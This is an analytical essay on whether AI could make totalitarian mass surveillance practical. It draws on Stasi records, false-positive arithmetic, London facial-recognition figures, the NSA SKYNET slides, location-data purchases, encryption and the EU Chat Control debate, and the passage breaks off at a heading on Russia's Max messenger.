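# Can AI make totalitarian mass surveillance practical? The limits of search, speech and image recognition

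## What mass monitoring requires and why it has needed so many people

In mass monitoring, officials examine a whole population's conduct or speech to find people worth suspecting. In targeted surveillance, the police already have a suspect and then tap that person's telephone or follow their car. States have long wanted to monitor everyone but have rarely managed it, largely because somebody had to read the letters and listen to the calls. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now match faces, transcribe speech and summarise documents, so states may be ceasing to depend on human readers and listeners.

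Surveillance is totalitarian when it aims to find and deter any independent political activity, whether or not that activity is an ordinary crime. Monitoring everyone is not enough to make it totalitarian. A bank that checks every card payment for fraud, for example, examines all its customers, but only for one kind of offence. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had the totalitarian aim. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the German Federal Archives' online collection of Stasi documents, the ministry's informers had to look out for anything "endangering the state", which ranged from a privately voiced opinion to organised political activity. A 1976 ministry directive set out covert methods for splitting up, paralysing and isolating opponents to prevent hostile acts. The usual targets, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, were independent peace, ecology and human-rights groups,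 people who had applied to emigrate, and active Christians.

Such a broad aim makes the work much harder. A detective looking for a stolen car knows what would count as finding it, but an officer looking for disloyalty has to consider even a remark at dinner and cannot list beforehand which words will matter.

Surveillance has three stages. Collection is obtaining the data, analysis is working out what the data shows, and action is doing something to the person. The Stasi's control of the post involved all three. Its officers, dressed in postal uniforms, worked in concealed rooms at the fifteen district sorting offices. In principle the country's entire mail passed through their hands, so collection was close to complete. Analysis began with the envelope. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, sorters compared names and addresses with large boards of wanted ones and pulled out suspicious letters.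 Couriers took these to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied most of them and resealed them, usually within twelve hours. The sorters also built up a card index of who wrote to whom. Action could mean keeping the letter or passing its contents to the department pursuing the writer. In October 1989 this work occupied 2,192 officers, who opened only a selection of the mail.

### The Stasi's staff and files

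Historians have been able to count the Stasi's staff with unusual care because citizens occupied its offices in the winter of 1989–90 and secured many of its records. In *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, Jens Gieseke used the ministry's personnel statistics to put the full-time staff at 91,015 on 31 October 1989. Western experts in the 1980s had guessed about 25,000. Only some 51% of the staff did operational work, even broadly defined. In a breakdown from the 1980s, guards made up 22% of the staff and political-operational officers 15%, while nearly 7% did typing. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk separately reached a similar estimate, that 40,000 to 50,000 of the staff took an active part in surveillance, according to Spiekermann (2014) in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*.

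The number of informers is disputed. The Stasi-Mediathek gives about 189,000 for 1989, or one for every 89 citizens. Kowalczuk considers a total of that size far too high. He argues that recruiters exaggerated because they were under pressure to show results, and that the ministry counted some people twice. He offers no exact figure but points to an internal report that listed 109,281 informers in 1988. In a population of roughly 16 million (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), the ratio of watchers to citizens depends heavily on who counts as a watcher.

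| Who counts as a watcher | Number | Inhabitants per watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff and informers, higher informer count | about 280,000 | 57 |
| Full-time staff and informers, lower informer count | about 200,000 | 80 |
| All full-time staff | 91,015 | 176 |
| Full-time staff in operational work | about 46,000 | 345 |
| Officers who ran informers | 12,000–13,000 | 1,230–1,330 |

The top row is the figure usually quoted in public. *The Stasi*, a history of the ministry, gives a similar ratio, with about one in fifty of 13 million adults working for the ministry in any given year of the 1970s and 1980s. The bottom row better shows who did the thinking, because it covers the officers who met the informers, judged what they brought and worked on the cases of suspects. If the higher informer count is right, each of these officers ran about fifteen informers.

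One surviving report shows how such an officer could spend an hour. In June 1989 an officer met an archivist, code name "Zentrum", at the archivist's flat for a meeting planned to last half an hour. The archivist felt unwell, and they put off most of their business for two weeks. His wife had just come back from Bavaria, and she described the landscape, the shops and the Germans' enthusiasm for Gorbachev. The officer wrote down her account, though he noted that it contained nothing of operational use.

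Spiekermann lists the Stasi archive's holdings in 2013 as about 111 kilometres of written files, including 12 kilometres of card indexes, and another 47 kilometres on microfilm. The written files alone amount to roughly seven millimetres of paper for every inhabitant of East Germany, even though the Stasi had destroyed most of its material from the surveillance of mail, telephones and radio. A considerable part of the holdings still had no index more than twenty years after the ministry was dissolved.

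### Listening as the bottleneck

Telephone tapping shows most clearly the gap between what the Stasi could collect and what it could understand. Angela Schmole's *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren* describes the work of Department 26, which tapped telephones and bugged rooms. On one day in October 1978, a single unit monitored fourteen lines between West and East Berlin and recorded 783 calls. From these it extracted 33 operationally significant items, about one for every 24 calls, along with 92 reports of moods and opinions. The significant items included one planned escape and four applications to emigrate. To find them, someone had to go through all the other material. In the 1960s, evaluators had played tapes several times to separate useful political information from talk about relatives' family troubles.

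Better machines then made recording easier without making listening faster. From 1986 the department installed a uniform system that recorded calls automatically, and by the end of the decade it could run nearly 20,000 taps at once in East Berlin alone. The whole department, across Berlin and the districts, had about a thousand full-time staff, most of them technicians by training. In the Leipzig district the Stasi tapped 248,325 calls in the first nine months of 1989, compared with 177,702 in all of 1985, and typed up 14,945 transcripts, or 6%. The Karl-Marx-Stadt district tapped 444,000 calls in the same nine months and produced 10,266 transcripts, just over 2%. It recorded far more calls than Leipzig but transcribed fewer, as one would expect if listeners and typists were in short supply. The low share of transcripts does not prove that nobody heard the other calls, since listeners may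 have found them too dull to transcribe.

For years the ministry tried to solve this by hiring more staff. Its staff grew by 123% between 1968 and 1982, according to Gieseke, and telephone surveillance at headquarters grew by 271%. When money ran short, the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a ceiling on staff numbers in January 1983. He cited the state of the economy and the small birth cohorts then reaching working age, and added that a large staff was itself a security risk. Growth slowed from about 4% a year to under 2%, but the total kept rising until 1987.

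The Stasi therefore had to choose whom to watch. Its own dictionary contained a "Focusing Principle", quoted in *The Stasi Files Unveiled*, that required officers to concentrate their people, time and equipment on chosen targets. The BStU, the German agency that long held the files, nevertheless writes that the ministry's staff and informers made "total surveillance" of East German society possible. This is fair in the sense that the Stasi could watch almost anyone, and people knew it. But the telephone figures do not support the claim that it followed what everyone was saying.

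A simple calculation shows how far it was from doing so. Take 10 million people and suppose that a state wants to hear two hours of talk a day from each. That makes 20 million hours of sound every day. A listener on an eight-hour shift hears eight of them, so the state needs

20,000,000 ÷ 8 = 2,500,000 listeners,

or one for every four people. Some corrections raise the figure and others lower it. People talk on Sundays too, so if listeners work five days in seven the state needs 3.5 million of them. On the other hand, a conversation between two monitored people has to be heard only once, and if all talk were of that kind the requirement would fall by half. Neither estimate leaves time for replaying an unclear passage or writing a report, and neither includes supervisors.

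Monitoring East Germany's 16 million people would have taken 4 million listeners by the uncorrected figure, about 44 times the ministry's entire staff. If all thousand members of Department 26 had done nothing but listen, they could have covered the daily talk of 4,000 people. The listeners would also need watching. Schmole records that in 1967 the Stasi tapped calls between its own head of foreign intelligence, Markus Wolf, and a retired colleague.

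### Surveillance and spying

The American security technologist Bruce Schneier bases an argument about AI on this shortage of listeners. His December 2023 essay, *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy on them plants a bug and reports what they said. Schneier's "surveillance" is narrower than the everyday word, and mass monitoring, as defined above, covers both activities.

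The two have had different histories because they produce different material. A phone's location, a card payment and the time of a call all arrive as entries in a table, which computers have long been able to sort. One of Schneier's examples is a request for every red sedan that used a certain road in the past month. Ordinary database software can answer that if cameras have logged the cars. But to find out from a recorded conversation whether someone intends to join a protest, someone first has to understand what was said. This is why, in his account, the internet made it possible to collect data on everyone but still left people to do the work of understanding what was said. Censors could search for forbidden words, but he calls that method coarse and easy to get around.

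He argues that language software removes the restriction. It can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page and sort millions of conversations by topic. A government could then ask who had discussed a subject in the past month or who was planning to attend a political protest, and it could search recordings made before anyone thought of the question. *AI and Spying*, Schneier's 2025 law-journal version, keeps the argument almost unchanged. He grants that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but says that people do too, and that software keeps improving and can run in millions of copies.

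The historical half of this argument is sound, and the Stasi's telephone figures support it. The half about AI has weaker support. Schneier points to products that summarise meetings and group conversations by subject, which is good evidence that a machine can do the task on ordinary material. But he gives no error rates for searching a whole population in which hardly anyone is of interest. Human listeners also make mistakes, but that doesn't establish how many innocent people such a search would pick out. The analogy with the Stasi is also incomplete, because an informer at a kitchen table both heard a remark and decided whether it was worth reporting. Software can make that decision, but it still needs a microphone in the kitchen. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, a running radio or an open tap could make a bugged conversation impossible to evaluate.

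### Terms for judging a search

Judging claims like Schneier's requires a few terms, and one example can illustrate most of them. Suppose 1,000 letters pass through a sorting office and 10 mention a plan to leave the country. A program flags 20 letters, 8 of which mention such a plan.

- Recall is the share of the wanted items that the program finds. Here it finds 8 of 10, so recall is 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%.
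- Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, here 8 of 20, or 40%.
- A false positive is an unwanted item that the program flags by mistake. There are 12 of them, out of 990 harmless letters, so the false positive rate is about 1.2%.
- The base rate is the share of the whole that really has the property in question. Ten letters in 1,000 make a base rate of 1%.

Even in this toy case, where the program wrongly flags only about one harmless letter in a hundred, most of its alerts are wrong because so few of the letters are harmful.

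An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, face, voice or image, so that similar things get similar lists. With only two numbers per list, "we have applied to go west" might become (0.9, 0.1) and "my brother wants out for good" (0.8, 0.2), while "the tram was late again" becomes (0.1, 0.9). The first two sentences share no words, but their lists are close together, so a search for one will find the other. The Stasi tried something similar by ear. Its voice bank held samples of some 2,000 opponents' voices, which staff described by features such as dialect and tone to recognise the speakers later.

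A language model is a general-purpose AI model that reads and writes text. If it is given the transcript of an hour-long telephone call and told to note any mention of emigration, it might answer in two lines that the caller's cousin has applied to leave and that the caller thinks this unwise. Department 26 needed a person to listen to the call to do this work.

Whether AI makes totalitarian mass monitoring practical depends on whether it can do this work for a whole population, accurately and cheaply enough for a state to act on the results. Where it falls short, it also matters whether a better model would solve the problem or whether the state would still struggle to collect the information or act on it.

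## How false alarms limit the screening of whole populations

In the example of the letters, most alerts were wrong because so few letters mentioned a plan to leave. This problem is far larger when a state screens a whole population for something rare.

A short formula gives its size. Take a population of N people and a base rate p, so that Np of them have the property in question. A filter with recall r correctly flags Nrp of these. The other N(1 − p) people lack the property, and a filter with false positive rate f wrongly flags Nf(1 − p) of them. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

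precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a country has 100 million adults, 1,000 of whom are plotting violence against the government, and its filter has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter flags 990 of the plotters and 999,990 of the other 99,999,000 adults. Precision is 990 ÷ 1,000,980, or about 0.1%, so an officer who picks an alert at random has roughly one chance in a thousand of finding a plotter.

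Better recall would hardly help, because a filter that caught every plotter would add only ten names to the list and leave a million innocent people on it. For half of the alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a thousand times lower than in the example. Schneier, who now expects AI to make mass spying possible, used the same kind of arithmetic in a 2006 *Wired* column to argue that data mining would not stop terrorism.

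The burden of a million alerts depends on how much work each one causes. If each took an officer one day, they would occupy 12,500 officers for eighty working days. That is about as many officers as the Stasi had running informers. A large police state could manage this once, but it could not keep up if the filter flagged another million every week.

### Staged screening

The usual remedy is staged screening, in which a cheap filter examines everyone and slower checks examine only the people it flags. This saves money and can also remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the state adds two checks to the filter above, each with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

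| Stage | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the first filter | 990 | 999,990 | 0.1% |
| After the second check | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| After the third check | 802 | 100 | 89% |

The state now has about 900 names, and most of them are plotters. But recall has fallen. The state misses 198 plotters, compared with ten using the first filter alone, which is a serious loss if it is trying to stop every attack.

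The table also assumes that the errors are independent, so that a person wrongly flagged by one check is no more likely than anyone else to be wrongly flagged by the next. In practice some innocent people resemble plotters in ways that every check will pick up, such as a reporter who telephones militants or a farmer who buys a lot of fertiliser. Suppose that 50,000 of the million people wrongly flagged at the first stage are lookalikes of this kind, and that each later check wrongly flags half of those who reach it. Then 12,500 of them remain after the last check, along with about 95 other innocent people, and precision falls from 89% to 6%. An ordinary test of the later checks would not reveal the problem, because only one person in 2,000 in a random sample of the population would be a lookalike, and the measured false positive rate would still be about 1%. Testers have to measure each later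 check on the people whom the earlier ones have flagged to find out how staging will perform.

Errors also remain correlated when a human makes the final check, because an officer who compares two photographs sees the same resemblance that misled the software, and may also trust the software. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on searches that compare a picture of an unknown suspect with police photograph collections. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

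Even independent evidence helps only if officers accept it. In February 2024 a street camera in London wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to a police watchlist. The South West Londoner reports that he showed officers several identity documents, but they held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him.

### Two London forces with opposite results

The cameras that picked out Thompson used live facial recognition. Software compares each passing face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find, and alerts an officer when the similarity score exceeds a threshold. Two police forces in London have used it with nearly the same false alert rate but very different precision.

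The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, scanned 3,147,436 faces in the year to September 2025 and received 2,077 alerts. Ten of these were false, and the deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The British Transport Police, which covers the railways, began a trial at London stations in February 2026. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces and had one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by the end of September the total had passed 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with still only the one false match.

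The Met therefore had one false alert for every 315,000 faces, and the railway police had one for about 330,000 by June. Yet 99.5% of the Met's alerts were correct and none of the railway police's were. A single false alert is weak evidence of a rate, because a system with three times the Met's false alert rate would still produce one or none in 330,000 faces about one time in six. But the Met had a similar result with fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras and the system gave one false alert. The cameras also found many wanted people.

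In the formula, f is almost the same for both places, so the difference in precision comes from rp, the share of passing faces that belong to someone on the list and that the system recognises. The Met had one correct alert for every 1,523 faces. At that rate, the first 330,000 faces at the stations would have produced about 217 correct alerts, so bad luck cannot explain why there were none.

A stricter setting does not explain it either. The British Transport Police say they use a threshold of 0.64 on NEC's NeoFace software, which is also the Met's typical setting, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Yet *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports the British Transport Police as saying they had set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people.

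The watchlists were very different, however. The Met looked for people wanted by the police or the courts, along with offenders under court-imposed conditions, and placed its cameras in high-crime areas. In Croydon, 61% of the offences linked to arrests had taken place in Croydon itself, so many of the wanted people had some tie to the streets where the cameras stood. The railway force listed only people of interest to itself, used only its own custody photographs, and concentrated on serious offences such as robbery and sexual assault, but its cameras scanned travellers from all over the country. According to Jaffer, its officers arrested four people wanted by other forces during these operations without help from the software. The trial's rules had kept such people off the watchlist.

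Records from Manchester show the effect of the crowd more clearly, because one force used watchlists of nearly the same size on different days. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* lists 9,343 watchlist entries for the city's marathon in April 2026 and 9,905 for a June day in the city centre.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | Faces per correct alert | Precision |
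|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,067 | 10 | 1,523 | 99.5% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | – | 0% |
| Manchester Marathon, 19 April 2026 | 59,774 | 2 | 1 | 29,887 | 67% |
| Manchester city centre, 24 June 2026 | 16,908 | 18 | 0 | 939 | 100% |

People on the watchlist appeared about thirty times as often in the city-centre crowd as at the marathon. Three alerts are too few to estimate the marathon's precision reliably, but it was lower than the city centre's, as the formula predicts.

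### What the trial figures leave out

None of these forces can count the people its cameras missed, because no one records anything when the software fails to flag a listed person. The Met adds one of its own officers to the system on a "blue list" and checks that the cameras recognise that officer, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. This shows that the equipment is working but does not measure how many wanted people get past.

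Measuring recall requires volunteers whose movements the testers know. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, who had walked through real crowds at five police deployments. Corsight's software, a rival to the NEC product used in London, recognised them on 89% of their passes at a threshold that some police deployments have used. Its recall ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. It gave a false alert for about one unlisted face in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 with 1,800 images. The recall figure may be too high, because the testers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras, and someone avoiding arrest might do that.

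If the Met's system also had a recall of 89%, it would have missed listed people about 255 times during the year. With the same recall, the railway system would miss three listed passers-by in a row only about once in 750 times, if the misses were independent. The railway result therefore means that either hardly anyone on the list came through the stations or the system worked much worse there than Corsight's did on the street. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) warns that busier areas can cause more misses, so the second explanation is possible, but the published counts are not enough to tell which is right.

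Precision also doesn't measure what happens after a correct alert. An alert is correct if the face belongs to the person on the list, even if that person has done nothing new. Fewer than half of the Met's 2,067 correct alerts led to an arrest, partly because officers also use the system to check on offenders living under court conditions.

An overall false alert rate also does not show whether some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others. Eight of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, and less often if fewer were black.

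### SKYNET and the search for unknown suspects

The Met's false positive rate is thousands of times lower than the 1% in the example of the plotters, but its task is also much easier. The police already know who they are looking for, and an officer can check on the spot whether each alert is correct. A state monitoring a whole population for hidden opponents has to infer from people's behaviour whether they are opponents.

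The best-known attempt is SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Slides leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept in 2015 describe how the agency analysed the phone records of about 55 million users in Pakistan to find al-Qaeda couriers. The software scored each phone on patterns of travel and calling, such as trips between certain cities or frequent changes of SIM card. At a setting that missed half of the known couriers, one version had a false positive rate of 0.18% and the best had 0.008%.

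These rates are low, but among 55 million people they would produce 99,000 and 4,400 false alerts. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers, the software would find 500 of them, and its precision would be 0.5% at the first rate and 10% at the second. A precision of 10% would be very good for choosing whom to investigate next, but appalling as grounds for killing someone.

The dispute is about both the rates and their use. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in the *Ars Technica* article *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, pointed out that the NSA had tested the software on 100,000 random phone users and only seven known couriers. It had trained the software on six of the couriers and tested whether it could find the seventh. Patrick Ball, a statistician who has testified at war crimes trials, told them that there were far too few known cases to train and test such a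 model. His criticism applies mainly to recall, which nobody can estimate well from seven people. The lower false positive rate is also uncertain, since 0.008% of 100,000 is only eight people.

The article's title went further than its evidence. Martin Robbins objected in *The Guardian* the same month that the slides did not show the software choosing targets for drone strikes. They are consistent with a system that gave human analysts a list of leads, and nobody outside the government has shown how much checking came between a high score and any action. Yet one of the agency's own examples of a high score was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work included interviewing Osama bin Laden. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A second check based on movements and calls would probably repeat the mistake, because a journalist who travels to meet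 militants will look like a courier in any such check.

### When the target is common and the state is ruthless

SKYNET and the example of the plotters both concern very rare people, but a totalitarian state has a broader target. Suppose that it wants to find everyone who criticises the government in private, and that 20% of its 100 million adults do so. The first filter, still with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, now flags 19.8 million critics and 800,000 other people, so its precision is 96%.

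Private criticism is harder to define than a violent plot, and a filter might do much worse on jokes, quotations and grumbling about the price of bread. But because the base rate is this high, precision would still be 71% with a false positive rate of 10%. The remaining difficulty is the number of alerts, since no state can interrogate or imprison 20 million people.

Such a state may also care less about its mistakes. Let B be the value to the state of punishing a real opponent, C the harm to the state from punishing an innocent person, and q the precision, or the share of alerts that are correct. Acting on every alert benefits the state when qB > (1 − q)C, or q > C / (B + C). The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read this as C = 10B, precision must exceed about 91%. A regime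 that sets C at a hundredth of B needs only about 1%. The Soviet leadership went that far in 1937, when it gave its regions numerical quotas for arrests and executions, which local officials had to fill whether or not they had found real opponents.

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that punishment controls people only if they can avoid it by obeying. When it falls on the obedient and the disobedient alike, people gain nothing by obeying and may do better to resist or to seek protection from the other side. A state that ignored false alarms would therefore undermine its own threat of punishment.

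How far the reply applies depends on r − f, the probability that a critic is flagged minus the probability that an obedient person is, rather than on precision. If everyone flagged receives the same penalty, obedience lowers a person's expected penalty by r − f times that penalty. With the filter above, the reduction is 98% of the penalty, whether the target is common or rare. Even in the search for plotters, where 999 alerts in 1,000 are wrong, a person who doesn't plot is far less likely to be penalized than one who does.

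Repeated screening weakens this defence. If the filter runs every month and its errors fall on different people each time, an obedient person has an 11% chance of a false alarm within a year and a 70% chance within ten. If the errors keep falling on the same people, most of the population stays safe, but 1% has nothing to gain from obeying. Precision also matters, because people cannot observe r and f and can only see which of their neighbours the police take away. They may conclude that innocence is no protection if nearly all of those neighbours were innocent, but if 96% really had criticised the government, they will probably conclude, as the regime intends, that they should not criticise it.

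The evidence that indiscriminate punishment backfires is mixed. Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it had not. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24% relative to the others. This counts against any general rule that harming innocent people always weakens a state's control, though the result covers only armed attacks during a war and does not show that the villagers became loyal.

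A regime also has some choice about how many errors it makes. It could impose a mild penalty, such as refusing a passport, on people flagged by the first filter and imprison only those who fail every check. If the errors were independent, the three stages described earlier would leave about 16 million critics and only 80 innocent people on the list. But errors in detecting something as vague as disloyalty would not be independent, because if one check wrongly flags a bitter joke as criticism, the next often will too.

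## What a state can and cannot collect

A filter can only find conversations that someone recorded. If a state's records capture a share c of the conduct it is looking for, and its filter has a recall of r on those records, the state finds only cr of the total. For example, if the records capture a third of a country's political talk, a filter with 99% recall finds about a third of that talk, and a perfect filter would add only a third of a percentage point. Nobody can measure c directly, but we can ask who holds each kind of record and what part of life produces it.

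### The main streams of data

| Stream | Who holds it | How a state gets it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Police, transport operators, shops, householders | Its own cameras, requests, legal orders | Streets, stations, shops | Most homes and countryside, usually all sound |
| Phone location | Mobile operators, app companies | Legal orders, direct connections, purchase | Almost anywhere a working phone goes | What the owner does there |
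| Call records | Mobile operators | Legal orders, direct connections | Who rang whom, when and for how long | What they said |
| Message content | Messaging companies, users' phones | Legal orders, state-run apps, seized phones | Remarks to people who are elsewhere | End-to-end encrypted text, unless the state reaches a device |
| Payments | Banks, card companies | Legal orders, compulsory reports | Card and online purchases | Cash, and often the items bought |
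| Travel | Airlines, railways, border agencies, road cameras | Passenger lists, its own cameras | Flights, border crossings, watched roads | Walking, cycling, tickets without names |
| Purchased commercial data | Data brokers | Contracts | Movements and habits of some app users | People whose apps pass on little |

Phone location comes closest to continuous coverage. To connect a call, a mobile network must identify which mast the phone is near, so the operator collects locations simply by providing the service. In *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court case, the police had obtained 127 days of one suspect's location records. The court counted 12,898 points, or about one every fourteen minutes. However, such records may show only the area around a mast, and they don't include what the suspect said.

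Cameras record far more detail about a much smaller part of life. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) remarks that London has cameras everywhere but nobody watching the footage. Software could watch it, but a state would first have to gather it from many separate owners. Number-plate readers are easier to use because they record each passing car as a line of text. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, a campaigning essay for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, Epstein (2026) objects that local police use the readers to track all drivers without a warrant, and that federal agencies often benefit from the results.

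Ordinary telephone calls are also easy to collect, because the network operator can hear them. A state that controls the network can record them in bulk, as Israel has done with Palestinian calls.

### Collection by purchase

The United States shows how much a government can collect without intercepting anything. When someone opens a free app, the app may instantly auction its advertising space. The information sent to bidders can include the phone's coordinates and its advertising number, which identifies the device. Losing bidders receive this information too, so a company can gather it from millions of auctions and sell records of where phones have been.

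*CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal government document showing that Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, bought data from this market to follow people's precise movements over time. Such data often comes from video games, dating services and fitness trackers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, bought similar tools that can monitor phones across whole neighbourhoods. Cox later reported that a Border Patrol unit also analyses financial data and has local police stop people who aren't suspected of a particular crime.

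Buying location data is attractive partly because it can avoid the need for a warrant. Since *Carpenter*, the police have needed one to demand extended location records from a mobile operator, but the FBI told the Senate that it still buys location data from third parties, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court backed fines on AT&T and Verizon for selling access to their customers' locations, Techdirt reports. That may restrain the operators, but brokers also get data from apps.

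The public does not know how many people these purchases cover. In September 2026, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies published its first report on them, with statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should require the same openness from law enforcement. Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026) describes a leaked list of the systems available to ICE, but a list of tools does not show how complete their data is. The data may include a detailed track of someone who plays phone games all day and hardly any trace of someone with few apps.

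A totalitarian state has less need to buy data at home, because it can order companies to hand the data over. Buying data is more useful to a government that needs warrants, or to one that wants to track people in another country.

### What end-to-end encryption hides

End-to-end encryption makes message content harder to obtain. An app without it usually scrambles a message only on the way to the company's server, where the company can read it. In an end-to-end encrypted conversation, only the participants' devices have the key, so two phones must agree on one through a server without revealing it to the server. A toy example with small numbers shows how they can do this.

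1. Anna's phone picks a secret number, 3, and Ben's picks 7. Neither phone sends its secret to anyone.
2. Both phones use the public numbers 5 and 23. Anna's raises 5 to the power of 3, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. Ben's does the same with the power of 7 and sends 17.
3. Anna's phone raises 17 to the power of 3, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 14. Ben's raises 10 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and also gets 14.
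4. Anna's phone uses 14 as the key to scramble her message. The server forwards the scrambled text, and Ben's phone uses the same key to restore it.

The server has 5, 23, 10 and 17, but not 14. With numbers this small, it could find 14 by trial and error, so real apps use related calculations with numbers far too large for that.

The encryption hides words, pictures and sound, but not the delivery. The server needs a destination for Ben's message, and it can log the message's time and size, or the length of a call. It also receives each phone's internet address, which often gives a rough location. Apps differ in how much of this they keep, but the mobile operator can still locate the phone and usually tell that it is using the app. If forty phones receive messages of the same size at six o'clock and are in the same square at seven, an officer can guess what the messages were about.

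### Ways around encryption

A state can order companies to help with surveillance. China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecom and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and decryption support, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). India's rules are narrower and require a large messaging service to be able to identify the first sender of a message, without disclosing the content, when a court or authorised official orders it in a serious case. A company that has no key to the messages cannot comply with an order for their content unless it changes its app.

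The police can also seize a phone and, once it is unlocked, read its owner's messages and whatever other people wrote in the same chats. One phone from a group of 200 may therefore expose all 200 members. But officers have to seize and unlock each phone, so the method suits arrests and border checks better than monitoring a whole population.

Scanning on the device would work on a much larger scale. Software on the phone examines a message before encrypting it. To find known images, it reduces each picture to a short fingerprint and reports the picture only if the fingerprint matches one on a list. No such list exists for new images or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. A model must instead judge what a picture shows or what a conversation means, which makes false alarms more likely.

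The encryption still works, but software has checked the message on somebody else's behalf. In 2021 a group of cryptography and security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. In November 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organisation, defended the matching of known images, arguing that it works, that companies already use it and that it protects privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. Both can be right about a short, fixed list of abuse images, since the software examines everyone's pictures but reports very few. The danger is that the same software would work equally well with a list of protest leaflets, and the phone's owner could not tell from the fingerprints what the list contained.

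### The European proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities require scanning for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted messages. Critics call the proposal Chat Control. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped an explicit duty to scan all private messages from its position, according to an account quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content.

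The European Parliament and EU governments continued to disagree about unencrypted messages. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), which draws on leaked papers, describes a dispute over whether companies may choose to scan all users or must scan suspected ones. The Parliament insisted on targeted searches approved by a judge, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). At least nine governments, however, wanted companies to be free to look for new images and grooming as well as known images. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

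The seventh round of talks ended without a result on 8 December 2026, according to BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch*. Breyer (2026), a long-standing opponent of the proposal, blames the governments in *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal* for rejecting a compromise that would have kept the current rules and adopted the undisputed parts of the bill.

The current rules come from an interim regulation that runs until 3 April 2028. The Parliament had opposed such scanning but voted for it in July 2026, according to n-tv's *EU-Parlament stimmt nun doch für umstrittene Chatkontrolle* (2026). The regulation allows companies to scan all their users' unencrypted messages for abuse material but does not require them to. This is mass monitoring, although its purpose is to find one kind of crime, not political opposition.

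### Russia's Max messenger

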